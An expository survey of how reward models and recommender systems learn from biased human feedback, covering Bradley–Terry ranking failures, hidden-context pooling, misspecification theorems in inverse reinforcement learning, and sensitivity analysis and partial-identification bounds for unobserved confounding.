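A Bradley–Terry model can rank the second-best response first even if most users choose the better response in every comparison. In an example from Xing, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and only quality affects users' choices, but users notice the difference between B and C much more easily than they notice what is good about A. This might happen if B and C are pieces of code with the same layout, so a missing step in C stands out, while A solves the problem in an unfamiliar way.

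The log-odds of choosing the better response are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, where ε is a small positive number. With ε set to 0.4, the example looks like this:

| Comparison | True reward gap | Attention | Log-odds | Observed win rate | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

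Trained on equal numbers of the three comparisons, the model gives A a reward of 0.98, B a reward of 1.11 and C a reward of 0. When the loss is at its minimum, a small change in any response's reward leaves the loss unchanged, which requires the response's total predicted wins to equal its total actual wins. A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% against A and 88% against C, an average of 64%. B therefore gets a higher reward than A because it beats C so often.

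The reversal also occurs for smaller values of ε. If C's reward is fixed at 0 and a and b are the fitted rewards of A and B, the two conditions for the minimum become approximately

2a − b = 2ε and 2b − a = 4ε,

which give a = 8ε/3 and b = 10ε/3. B always comes out ahead.

The fitted ranking also depends on how often the developer has users compare each pair. If users had compared A with B one and a half times as often as each of the other pairs, the model with ε at 0.4 would have put A first. The responses and the users' win rates would be the same, so a developer could change the apparent preference just by changing the sampling plan.

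Unlike many errors in this field, this one shows up in the data. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C must add up to the log-odds of A over C. Here the first two add up to 2.4, while the third is 0.4. Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The inconsistencies made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with the 2.5% that chance alone would produce. The excess is statistically significant but small, and it weakens if ties count as half a win for each side. Pooling votes across many prompts and people can also produce inconsistencies unrelated to attention.

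### Users who want different things

Almost the same win rates can arise among users who pay full attention but disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives an example with three groups of users who always choose the response they value more.

| Share of users | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
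| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Average win rate | 60% | 65% | 25% |

A beats B and C 60% of the time each, and B beats C 90% of the time. A also has the highest average value, yet a Bradley–Terry model ranks B first. These win rates are within two percentage points of those in Xing's example, so a developer who saw only the comparisons could hardly tell whether users had disagreed or overlooked something.

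Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects users' judgements but is not an input to the reward model, such as who is judging or by what standard. They prove that, with hidden context, a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss ranks responses by their average win rate against the alternatives. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it on each ballot. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can assign any score to any response.

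*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) says the Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other head-to-head, and cites this as a known failure. Whether it is a failure here is debatable, because a developer might reasonably prefer B as a compromise that gives everyone some value, while A gives 40% of users nothing. The problem is that a developer who adopts the Bradley–Terry loss also adopts this voting rule, probably without having considered any others.

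A second drawback is that comparisons record which response a user prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot, most of whose users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. If the information is a slight nuisance to 80% of users, worth −1, and is worth 20 to the rest, its average value is 3.2. But responses that include it lose 80% of their comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. Ignoring the strength of preferences can also be useful, because it stops a small group with extreme preferences from dominating the reward.

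Under some conditions, pooling does not change the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by average value if users' deviations from that average are independent and identically distributed across responses. The result excludes some unusual distributions. Ordinary random errors of judgement might meet these conditions. The Pell Grant example doesn't, because opinions about the grants vary far more than opinions about most other content.

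The comparisons cannot show which response has the higher average value. Suppose that half of users prefer A and half prefer B. The first half might lose 1 unit by getting B instead of A while the second half gains 3, so B is better on average. Or the first half might lose 3 while the second gains 1, so A is better. Both cases produce an even split, however many users the developer asks. Ratings on a numerical scale could distinguish the two cases, if users used the scale in the same way.

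Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured the effect of pooling on HH-RLHF, this time without giving the reward models data on each annotator's aim. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on helpfulness judgements scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one in 52% of cases. For a model trained only on harmlessness judgements, the figure was 4%, but that model was no better than chance at identifying helpful answers to ordinary prompts. The model trained on both kinds of judgement scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of cases. Pooling therefore made the reward model considerably worse for a developer who wanted harmlessness to take priority whenever the two aims conflicted.

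Their remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of values for each response instead of a single one. A wide range suggests that people judged the response by different standards. Scoring each response by the bottom of its range cut the jailbreak figure to 13% in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The improvement came from this scoring rule, since without it both versions preferred the harmful answer more often than the ordinary pooled model did. The method still requires an assumption about how values vary between users, but a developer can use it to limit some of the damage without knowing anyone's aim.

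### Results or decisions

Developers must also decide what people judge when they compare sequences of actions, such as a robot's two attempts at a task. Under the usual model, people compare the total reward earned during each sequence. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose that people instead compare regret, which is how far each sequence falls short of the best possible decisions.

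Suppose a robot starts five steps from its goal and loses one point per step. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips earn −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. In the first clip the robot makes no mistakes, so its regret is 0. In the second it ends up seven steps from the goal, so it will lose nine points in total instead of five, which is a regret of 4. The regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip.

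If people do judge by regret, a developer who assumes that they judge by total reward will misread their choices. To explain a 98% preference, the developer would have to infer that each step towards the goal earns two points more than each step away, although both really cost one point. This mistake is fairly harmless here, because the robot still learns to approach the goal. Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a simple grid world and found that the regret model predicted them better and produced behaviour that served people's interests better. However, the regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is less likely when they lack expertise in the task.

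### How much error can reward inference tolerate?

The most general theorems about wrong behaviour models come from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from a person's actions rather than from comparisons. Researchers in this field often assume Boltzmann rationality, which means that the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ). Q is the total future reward the person can expect after taking the action, and β measures how reliably they choose well. With only two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with βQ in place of the reward.

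Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which errors the standard models tolerate, given unlimited data. The answer depends on how much the developer needs from the learned reward:

- If the learned reward only has to imply the same best course of action as the true one, the Boltzmann model tolerates any person who takes every action sometimes and the best action most often.
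- If it has to rank all courses of action correctly, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong value of β.
- A model that assumes people always act optimally tolerates no errors at all, even by the weaker standard.

None of these models tolerates a mistake about how much people discount future rewards or about how actions affect the world.

The first result is consistent with Xing's example, where most users chose correctly every time and the model still got the best response wrong, because Skalse and Abate assume that the behaviour model can reproduce the data exactly. Some set of Q values can always match the action probabilities in demonstrations. With comparisons, two reward gaps have to fit three win rates, and no pair of gaps can do so in Xing's example. The tolerance that Skalse and Abate prove for demonstrations therefore doesn't carry over to reward models trained on comparisons.

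Under these theorems, even a small change in the ranking counts as a failure. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask instead whether a small error in the behaviour model leads to only a small error in the reward. They measure error in the behaviour model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. They measure error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

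Hong and colleagues first prove that when actions can vary continuously, as with the angle of a steering wheel, a behaviour model can be arbitrarily close to the truth in every situation and still lead to an error in the inferred reward more than half as large as the largest possible one. The proof constructs a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, except that under one particular reward they strongly prefer the exact actions in the dataset. Each preference covers such a narrow range of actions that it hardly changes the KL divergence between the model and the person's behaviour. But the dataset is then strong evidence for that reward, which a developer using the standard model would miss. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist, since someone who loves turning the wheel by 31.4 degrees would normally also like turning it by 31.5.

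The paper's second theorem rules out such cases. It requires the log-probability of each action, as a function of the reward parameters, to curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount c, for both the real person and the model. It also requires the data to have a single best-fitting reward under the true behaviour model. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most 2/c times the average KL divergence between the person's true behaviour and the model's predictions, so halving the divergence halves the bound.

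In a Bradley–Terry comparison where attention multiplies the reward gap, the constant c can be at most a quarter of the square of attention. The multiplier 2/c is therefore at least 8 when attention is 1, and at least 800 when it is 0.1. So if users barely notice the differences between responses, the theorem permits large errors in the reward even when the behaviour model is nearly right.

Hong and colleagues found that more accurate behaviour models led to more accurate inferred rewards in simulated navigation tasks and a lunar-landing game. In one test, they trained a program to imitate ten people playing the game. As they moved their behaviour model step by step from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the inferred reward became steadily more accurate. This is encouraging, but the only unknown was the position of the landing pad, which is far simpler than what people want from a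 chatbot. In other simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality did much more harm than irrationality of a type the developer knew. For example, a person who looks only a few steps ahead may walk to a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a larger one further away. A developer using the Boltzmann model would treat this as evidence that the distant reward is not much larger.

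Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that Hong and colleagues measure errors in the reward by how much its parameters change. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes the parameters greatly but changes no decision, while replacing rewards of 0.01 with −0.01 barely changes them but can reverse every decision. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is zero only when two rewards rank all courses of action identically, and they conclude that very mild errors in the behaviour model can cause very large errors in the reward. They also object that the optimistic theorem requires a single best-fitting reward, when most real problems have several. Hong and colleagues accept that this requirement is strong and set aside the question of identification.

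Developers who learn from user feedback can't set that question aside. With copies, for example, no single reward fits best unless the developer first assumes something about readiness. A good fit to the data also doesn't show that the KL divergence in the theorem is small, because the theorem compares the model with the person at the true reward, which the developer doesn't know. In the earlier example where users chose A 73% of the time because its format outweighed B's two-unit advantage, a Bradley–Terry model fits the choices perfectly. But at the true reward, the model predicts that only 12% of users will choose A, so the KL divergence is about 1. A developer who judged the model by its fit would put the divergence at zero.

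## How strong must a hidden confounder be to change the result?

A developer cannot tell from a log whether satisfied and dissatisfied users with the same recorded features rate equally often, but can work out how much the two groups' rating frequencies would have to differ to overturn a conclusion. Sensitivity analysis does this by relaxing an assumption by a stated amount and finding which results are then possible. If a conclusion holds for every plausible amount, the developer doesn't need to know the exact one.

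### From smoking to propensities

*Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Byun, Sam and colleagues, 2024) traces sensitivity analysis back to a 1959 paper by Jerome Cornfield and colleagues on smoking and lung cancer. Smokers got lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers, and sceptics suggested that a hidden factor, such as a gene, caused both smoking and cancer. Cornfield and colleagues showed that, to explain this difference, the factor would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If smoking has no effect, smokers can have a higher risk only because more of them carry the factor. Even if people without the factor never got cancer, each group's risk would be proportional to the share who carry it, so a ninefold difference in risk requires at least a ninefold difference in that share.

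Later models apply similar reasoning to propensities. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum's model compares two people with the same recorded features and limits how far their odds of receiving a treatment can differ. For preference data, the "treatment" can be giving a rating. The marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, instead compares true odds with estimated odds. If p is the propensity estimated from the recorded features and p̃ is the true propensity, which may also depend on hidden factors or on the user's verdict, the model assumes that

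1/Λ ≤ [p̃/(1 − p̃)] / [p/(1 − p)] ≤ Λ.

When Λ is 1, the true and estimated propensities are equal, which is unconfoundedness. Larger values allow stronger hidden confounding.

In the second explanation of the code-and-chat log, 10% of all chat users rate the answer, but 16% of satisfied users and 6% of dissatisfied users do. The odds of rating for satisfied users are 1.71 times the overall odds, and the overall odds are 1.74 times those for dissatisfied users, so this explanation is possible if Λ is at least 1.74. On Rosenbaum's scale the figure would be about 3, because satisfied users have about three times the odds of dissatisfied ones. Kallus and Zhou (2018) point out in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* that equal values on the two scales generally mean different things.

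### From Λ to a range of estimates

A chat rating has an IPS weight of ten because it stands for itself and nine unrated answers. The developer already knows the verdict on the rated answer, so hidden confounding changes only how many unrated answers it stands for. Rearranging Tan's inequality gives the range of possible weights:

1 + (1/p − 1)/Λ ≤ w ≤ 1 + (1/p − 1)Λ.

With Λ at 1.75, a chat rating can have a weight between 1 + 9/1.75 = 6.1 and 1 + 9 × 1.75 = 16.75. Satisfaction is highest if the 64 favourable ratings get the largest weight and the 36 unfavourable ones get the smallest. The ratings then represent 1,072 satisfied and 221 dissatisfied users, so satisfaction is 83%. Swapping the weights gives the lowest satisfaction, 39%.

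The upper figure is too high, because the weights add up to 1,293 answers when the assistant gave only 1,000. With the total fixed at 1,000, at least 221 users must be dissatisfied, so at most 779 can be satisfied. At the other extreme, at most 603 users are dissatisfied, which leaves at least 397 satisfied. The range narrows to between 40% and 78%. Jacob Dorn and Kevin Guo formalised this way of narrowing the range in 2022, with a separate constraint for every combination of recorded features.

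| Λ | Satisfaction with code | Satisfaction with chat | Even mix of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 64% | 72% |
| 1.25 | 78–82% | 56–70% | 67–76% |
| 1.5 | 75–83% | 48–75% | 61–79% |
| 1.75 | 73–84% | 40–78% | 56–81% |
| 2 | 70–85% | 35–80% | 53–83% |

The ranges are wider for chat because nine tenths of the chat answers have no rating, compared with half of the code answers. A larger log would not narrow the ranges. They leave out sampling error. Including it would widen the chat ranges considerably, because the 64% estimate comes from only 100 ratings and has a standard error of about five points.

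### The tipping point

Suppose the developer wants to conclude that code answers satisfy more users than chat answers. The estimates differ by 16 points, about three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the two ranges meet at a tipping point of about Λ = 1.5, where both kinds of answer could satisfy 75% of users. Without the requirement that the weights add up to 1,000, the ranges would meet at 1.34, so including it shows that the finding is noticeably more robust.

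To reach the tipping point, dissatisfied chat users would have to rate 14% of the time and satisfied ones 9%. For code, satisfied users would have to rate 53% of the time and dissatisfied ones 40%. Neither difference is large, but it is odd that they run in opposite directions. If dissatisfied users are at least as likely to rate as satisfied ones for both kinds of answer, the tipping point rises to about 2.0. If satisfied users are at least as likely to rate for both, it rises to 2.6. A developer who knows only the direction of the confounding can therefore defend the conclusion against a much stronger confounder.

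The same calculation works for comparisons. Suppose a tenth of the users who see two responses vote for the better one, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a reward gap. The table shows how large Λ must be before most users might prefer the losing response.

| Estimated reward gap | Share of votes for the winner | Λ at which the order could reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.36 |
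| 1 | 73% | 1.95 |
| 2 | 88% | 4.5 |

A reward model can therefore be reliable about clear differences even if voters are somewhat unrepresentative. But when several good responses have similar rewards, very slight confounding could change which one it scores highest.

### Training against the worst case

Kallus and Zhou use the range of weights to choose a policy, a rule for deciding which treatment each person receives. For each candidate policy, they find the weights within the range that make it look worst compared with a baseline, such as current medical practice. They then choose the policy whose worst case is best.

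Suppose a survey shows that an older version of the assistant satisfies 60% of chat users, and the 64% estimate is for a new version. At Λ = 1.1, the new version satisfies at least 60.8%, so the developer should switch. At Λ = 1.2, the figure could be as low as 57.5%, so the developer should keep the older version. Under this method, the developer switches only if the new version's lower bound at the assumed Λ is above the older version's 60%.

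The method compares each candidate policy with a baseline. If the baseline is itself a candidate, the chosen policy's worst case is no worse than the baseline, because the baseline cannot be worse than itself. Kallus and Zhou prove that the chosen policy therefore does no harm relative to the baseline, apart from a sampling error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The theorem holds even though the data don't identify the effect of any treatment. But it requires the true weights to lie within the assumed range, so a developer who sets Λ too low loses the guarantee.

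Kallus and Zhou tested the method on hormone replacement therapy, a well-known case of hidden confounding. An observational study had suggested that the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%, but researchers stopped the hormone therapy part of a parallel randomised trial early because the women receiving it had dangerously high rates of heart disease. One proposed explanation is that women who chose the therapy had healthier habits that their records didn't show. Kallus and Zhou trained policies on 48,458 women from the observational study and evaluated them on data from the trial, using blood pressure as the outcome and adding an artificial benefit for treatment. Policies that relied on unconfoundedness did harm, while the robust ones improved on the baseline across a range of artificial benefits.

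A large Λ can make the method reject real improvements, because it guards against weights that are possible but unlikely. Kallus and Zhou offer a less cautious version that also limits the total change in the weights, which suits cases where only a few people have unusual hidden reasons for their choices. Sharper bounds can also avoid unnecessary caution. Kallus and Zhou divide by the total of the weights, which corresponds to the wider chat range of 39% to 83%. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) seeks tighter bounds for the same problem.

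### The Robust Deconfounder

*Addressing Unmeasured Confounder for Recommendation with Sensitivity Analysis* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applies worst-case training to recommender systems. Its Robust Deconfounder (RD) first computes the range of weights for each user-item pair. Training then alternates between moving the weights within their ranges to increase the recommender's loss and updating the recommender to reduce it.

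One weakness of the IPS version of RD is that its formula doesn't limit the total of the weights. Prediction errors are never negative, so the loss is greatest when every weight is at its maximum. At Λ = 1.75 in the code-and-chat example, every chat rating would count 16.75 times and every code rating 2.75 times, whether favourable or not. A model that predicts satisfaction separately for code and chat would still learn 80% and 64%, as with ordinary IPS. If the total were fixed, the worst-case weights would depend on which ratings were favourable, and the model would learn 72.5% for code and 50% for chat. These are the safest predictions given the ranges in the table above, but not necessarily the most accurate.

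A second version, Benchmarked RD (BRD), avoids this weakness by comparing the recommender's errors with those of an existing model. The difference can be positive or negative, so the worst case gives more weight to ratings that the recommender predicts worse than the existing model and less weight to those it predicts better. Like Kallus and Zhou, Ding and colleagues prove a no-harm theorem, which again requires the true weights to lie within the range.

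They tested the methods on ratings of songs (Yahoo), coats (Coat) and short videos (Product). Each dataset includes ratings of randomly assigned items, and they reserved most of these ratings for testing. The table shows how often each method ranked an item the user liked above one the user disliked, averaged over users.

| Dataset and estimator | Ordinary version | With RD | With BRD |
|---|---|---|---|
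| Yahoo, IPS | 0.654 | 0.679 | 0.681 |
| Yahoo, doubly robust | 0.663 | 0.679 | 0.680 |
| Coat, IPS | 0.661 | 0.671 | 0.682 |
| Coat, doubly robust | 0.669 | 0.680 | 0.677 |
| Product, IPS | 0.659 | 0.668 | 0.675 |
| Product, doubly robust | 0.661 | 0.679 | 0.683 |

Both methods gave modest gains in every case. To simulate a stronger confounder, the team also hid up to 80% of the favourable song ratings from the training data. The ordinary estimators did worse than when the team hid ratings at random, while RD and BRD outperformed them at every level and usually gained most at 80%. Versions of RD that drew weights at random from the range, or added random noise to them, did worse than the worst-case search, which suggests that the search itself helps, beyond any general benefit from varying the weights.

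However, Ding and colleagues chose Λ and other settings by checking performance on a small set of the randomised ratings. The results therefore show that RD can work well when the developer has some randomised data for tuning, but not how well it works when the developer has to guess Λ from an ordinary log. A developer with randomised ratings can also use them to correct the estimates directly, as a later section explains.

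### One bound for everyone

RD uses the same Λ for every user and item. Li (2026) objects in *PUID* that hidden confounding probably varies, because a system knows much more about some users and items than about others. A single bound may be too loose where profiles are complete and too tight where they are sparse. The objection is reasonable, since a long conversation with a chat assistant, for example, may reveal why a user rated an answer, while a single short question reveals almost nothing.

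Li's remedy is to calculate a separate bound for each pair of user and item:

Λ = α × (information from user features) + β × (further information from item features).

Information here means how much the features reduce uncertainty about whether the log contains feedback for that pair. Li sets α and β by hand. Li argues that hidden confounders matter less when recorded features predict exposure well, but the formula seems to contradict this, because it makes the bound larger in that case. The formula also allows Λ to fall below 1, where the lower limit on a weight would exceed the upper limit.

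The argument for inferring hidden confounding from recorded features is also weak. Li assumes that hidden features provide information in proportion to recorded ones, and tests this by hiding some of the features in a set of film ratings. The hidden features always provided positive information, which was inevitable because extra features can never increase uncertainty on average. The ratio between the information from recorded and hidden user features ranged from 0.12 to 33, which is hard to reconcile with proportionality. More fundamentally, a feature that predicts exposure is a confounder only if it also affects preference, and the formula doesn't measure that.

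In Li's experiments, replacing RD's single bound with separate ones raised the ranking score by 0.002 to 0.009 in all six comparisons on Yahoo, Coat and KuaiRec, a short-video dataset. With a benchmark model, separate bounds scored higher in five of six comparisons. The exception was IPS on KuaiRec, where BRD, which uses a single bound, scored 0.768 against 0.764. After Li removed 80% of the Coat training data, the single bound scored higher in three of four comparisons.

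These differences are small compared with the effect of other design choices. Ordinary IPS scored 0.593 on the Yahoo data in Li's experiments and 0.654 in Ding and colleagues' experiments. Li's results are therefore only weak evidence that separate bounds help, and since the formula conflicts with its rationale, any benefit may have a different cause.

### Choosing Λ

The main objection to all these methods is that Λ is itself untestable. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that data cannot reveal the true propensities, so a log compatible with Λ = 1 is also compatible with Λ = 5. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that RD works with a predefined bound and cannot guarantee unbiasedness. *Debiasing Recommendation by Learning Identifiable Latent Confounders* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) objects that bounding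 the confounding doesn't identify users' preferences. This is true, but assuming that Λ is at most 1.5 is weaker than assuming that it is exactly 1, as ordinary IPS requires.

A developer can avoid choosing Λ by reporting the tipping point and letting readers judge whether confounding that strong is plausible. *Sensitivity analysis of individual treatment effects*, by Jin, Ren and Candès, reports a tipping point for each person, which is the minimum confounding that would explain away the evidence that a treatment affected them. For a reward model, a developer could similarly report a tipping point for each pair of responses and have annotators check the pairs with the lowest tipping points.

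The developer can also benchmark Λ against recorded variables by leaving one out of the propensity model, measuring how much the estimated odds change, and asking whether a hidden variable could plausibly change them as much. Byun and colleagues used this kind of comparison to study racial inequity in the allocation of Paxlovid, a Covid-19 drug, among high-risk patients. They concluded that hidden confounders as strong as important recorded variables could not explain the inequity.

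The code-and-chat log illustrates both the method and a problem with it. Without the topic, the estimated propensity would be 30% for every answer, because users rated 600 of the 2,000 answers. That estimate understates the true odds of a rating by a factor of 2.3 for code and overstates them by a factor of 3.9 for chat. A hidden variable that affected rating as strongly as topic does would therefore require a Λ of 3.9, well above all three tipping points for the comparison of code and chat.

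Yet leaving out the topic would change the estimate of overall satisfaction only from 72% to 77%. Topic strongly affects whether users rate an answer, but it is less closely related to whether they are satisfied. The worst case at Λ = 3.9 assumes a variable that is as closely related to satisfaction as the log allows, so this benchmark makes the conclusion look more fragile than it probably is. For regression models, *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) addresses this problem with measures, designed for routine reporting, that account for a confounder's relationship to both the treatment and the outcome.

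Benchmarks can also understate how strong a hidden confounder might be. If a log records only weak variables, such as the time of day and the length of the answer, leaving one out will barely change the propensities, and the developer may conclude that a small Λ is enough. But the user's opinion may affect feedback far more than any recorded variable does. The radio listeners in Marlin and colleagues' study, for instance, said they rated songs they loved much more often than songs they felt neutral about. Their answers don't directly give a value of Λ, but they suggest that a bound based on the time of day would be much too small.

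## What can be concluded without the untestable assumption?

As Λ grows, the ranges in the last section widen towards a limit that requires no assumption about who gives ratings. A developer can start from that limit and add assumptions one at a time. In this approach, known as partial identification, the data and assumptions at each step restrict the estimand to a range of values called the identified set.

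### The worst and best cases

The basic calculation, which goes back to work by James Robins in 1989 and Charles Manski in 1990, fills in every missing answer with the least favourable value, then with the most favourable. In the code-and-chat log, 64 of the 1,000 chat users gave a favourable rating and 900 gave no rating. Chat therefore satisfied between 6.4% of its users, if all 900 were dissatisfied, and 96.4%, if all 900 were satisfied. For code, with 400 favourable ratings and 500 missing ones, the limits are 40% and 90%. Each interval is as wide as the share of users who didn't rate, so a larger log narrows it only if a larger share of users rate.

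The share of satisfied users could therefore be up to 83.6 percentage points higher for code than for chat, or up to 56.4 points lower. This interval is 140 points wide, the sum of the two missing shares. Such an interval can exclude zero only if the missing shares add up to less than 100%. If users rate both kinds of answer equally often, more than half of them must rate for the interval to show which kind is better. On the Meta chatbot, about 0.1% of messages received a heart, which is far below half.

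Gabriel, Sjölander and Sachs (2020), in *Nonparametric bounds for causal effects in imperfect randomized experiments*, note that medical trial statisticians almost always make the pessimistic calculation when outcomes are missing. Gabriel and colleagues reanalysed a trial that randomly assigned infants either to eat peanut products regularly or to avoid them until the age of five. Although some children dropped out and some parents ignored their assignment, every interval for the effect excluded zero, which confirmed that eating peanuts early reduces the risk of a peanut allergy.

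### What each assumption adds

Suppose the developer assumes that satisfied users are at least as likely to rate as dissatisfied ones. Then the users who rated are at least as satisfied as users in general, so overall satisfaction is at most 64% for chat and 80% for code. The lower limits don't change, because the worst case is consistent with this assumption. The table compares the assumption with some alternatives.

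| Assumption | Chat | Code | Code minus chat, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4–96.4% | 40–90% | −56.4 to 83.6 |
| Satisfied users are at least as likely to rate | 6.4–64% | 40–80% | −24 to 73.6 |
| Dissatisfied users are at least as likely to rate | 64–96.4% | 80–90% | −16.4 to 26 |
| Satisfied users are at least as likely to rate chat, and dissatisfied users code | 6.4–64% | 80–90% | 16 to 83.6 |
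| Satisfaction changes the chance of rating by the same factor for both | 23–80% | 40–90% | 10 to 20 |
| Rating is unrelated to satisfaction | 64% | 80% | 16 |

If the bias has the same direction for chat and code, either kind of answer could still be better. If the directions differ as in the fourth row, code must be better. The directions might differ this way if users rate code mostly to complain that it failed and rate chat mostly to express thanks.

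The fifth row allows the bias to run in either direction but assumes that it is equally strong for code and chat. Let k be a satisfied user's chance of rating divided by a dissatisfied user's chance. The odds that a user is satisfied are then the odds among those who rated, divided by k. Among those who rated, the odds are 400 to 100, or 4, for code and 64 to 36, or 1.78, for chat, so code is ahead whatever the value of k. The log rules out values of k below 0.44 or above 6, because some code users would then need a chance of rating above 100%. Within those limits, satisfaction with either kind of answer remains very uncertain, but code is ahead by between 10 and 20 points.

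### Instruments

An instrument is a variable that changes what people do, has no effect of its own on the outcome, and is unrelated to the hidden factors that affect it. Suppose the assistant randomly shows half of its chat users a message inviting praise and the other half a message inviting complaints:

| Message | Favourable ratings | Unfavourable ratings | Possible satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
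| Inviting praise | 35% of users | 5% of users | 35–95% |
| Inviting complaints | 8% of users | 40% of users | 8–60% |

Because the developer assigned the messages at random, the same share of users should be satisfied in both groups, apart from sampling error. That share must lie in both intervals, so it is between 35% and 60%. If the intervals had not overlapped, the developer would have known that something was wrong, for instance that the message had changed how satisfied users were. An overlap doesn't rule out such an effect.

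Instruments also help when people choose their own treatment. *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification* (Cui, 2021) uses one to study whether education beyond high school raises young men's wages. The instrument is whether the men grew up near a four-year college, which affects whether they continue their education but supposedly has no other effect on their wages. For a chat assistant, the instrument could be a random offer of a new version, which users can decline.

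In such an experiment, filling in missing answers gives limits on the effect of offering the new version, which may differ from the effect of using it. Gabriel and colleagues warn that these limits can be much narrower than the correct ones and can exclude the effect of use.

In 1997, Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl found the tightest possible limits for experiments with no missing outcomes. Their method sorts users into 16 types, according to which version they would use with and without the offer and whether each version would satisfy them. The data determine certain sums of the types' shares, and linear programming finds the largest and smallest average effects compatible with those sums. Every value between these limits is compatible with the data and the assumptions. Robins's 1989 limits for the same problem were sometimes wider than necessary. When outcomes are missing, assuming that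 nobody would do the opposite of what they were offered can narrow the range further.

### Bounds on choices

Comparisons can leave preferences uncertain even if every user makes a choice, because some users choose without looking at both options. *Attention Overload* (Cattaneo, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) derives limits for this case. In its model for lists, users read from the top, stop at some point and choose the option they prefer among those they have seen, or choose nothing if they haven't looked at any.

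Suppose an assistant lists response A above response B, and 60% of users choose A, 30% choose B and 10% choose neither. Everyone who chose B has seen both and prefers B. Those who chose A may prefer it or may never have reached B. To find out how many reached B, the developer also shows B alone, and 10% of users again choose nothing. Cattaneo and colleagues assume that the chance of moving on to the next option depends only on the options that remain. Under this assumption, 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of users reach B.

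The other 19% could prefer either response, so between 30% and 49% of users prefer B, and most prefer A. The width of this interval always equals the probability that a user didn't reach B. If the developer also assumes that reaching B is unrelated to preferring it, the interval shrinks to a single value, 30/81 = 37%.

Randomising the order puts limits on the share of users who prefer B, without any estimate of how many users reached the second response. If 30% choose B when it comes second, at least 30% prefer B. If 55% choose A when A comes second, at most 45% prefer B. These limits still depend on the assumption that users who look at both responses choose the one they prefer.

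Cattaneo and colleagues applied their methods to an experiment in which people repeatedly chose between ways of travelling. For the 37 people in the main comparison, the model estimated that 37% preferred option D to option C, while 27% had ranked D above C when asked. Treating each choice as independent, the researchers got a 95% interval of 22% to 64% for the model's estimate. The upper end rose to 100% when they dropped the assumptions about how people move down the list and how this relates to their preferences. But 37 people are too few to show clearly what those assumptions contribute. Even under the full model, the interval reached 100% once the analysis allowed for links between choices by the same person.

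Similar reasoning applies when people rank only some of the options. *Causal Inference with Ranking Data* (Atsusaka, 2023) treats the missing ranks as a selection problem and derives limits from the logic of rankings. For example, if a user ranks only a first and second choice among five responses, each of the other three must rank third, fourth or fifth.

### Adding what people say

Surveys can supply some of the information that choices lack. *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) uses people's answers to hypothetical questions to control for hidden differences between them. Its key assumption is that the same hidden traits drive both the answers and the choices, and that people with different relevant traits give different answers. It doesn't assume that people do what they say.

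Suppose half of an assistant's users choose detailed answers, and 70% of them are satisfied. The developer wants to know what share of all users would be satisfied with detailed answers. In a survey, 50% of all users say they like detail, compared with 80% of those who chose detailed answers. If the developer can match survey answers to satisfaction, they might find that, among users who chose detailed answers, 80% of those who say they like detail were satisfied, and 30% of the others were. The answer is then 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%.

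If the survey was anonymous, the developer can't match its responses to the log, and the data give only a range. At one extreme, detailed answers satisfied everyone in the log who said they didn't like detail, and at the other they satisfied none of them. The answer lies between 44% and 81%, compared with 35% and 85% without the survey. Losing the match makes the answer much less precise in this example, although Méango and colleagues prove that adding an unmatched survey never widens the range.

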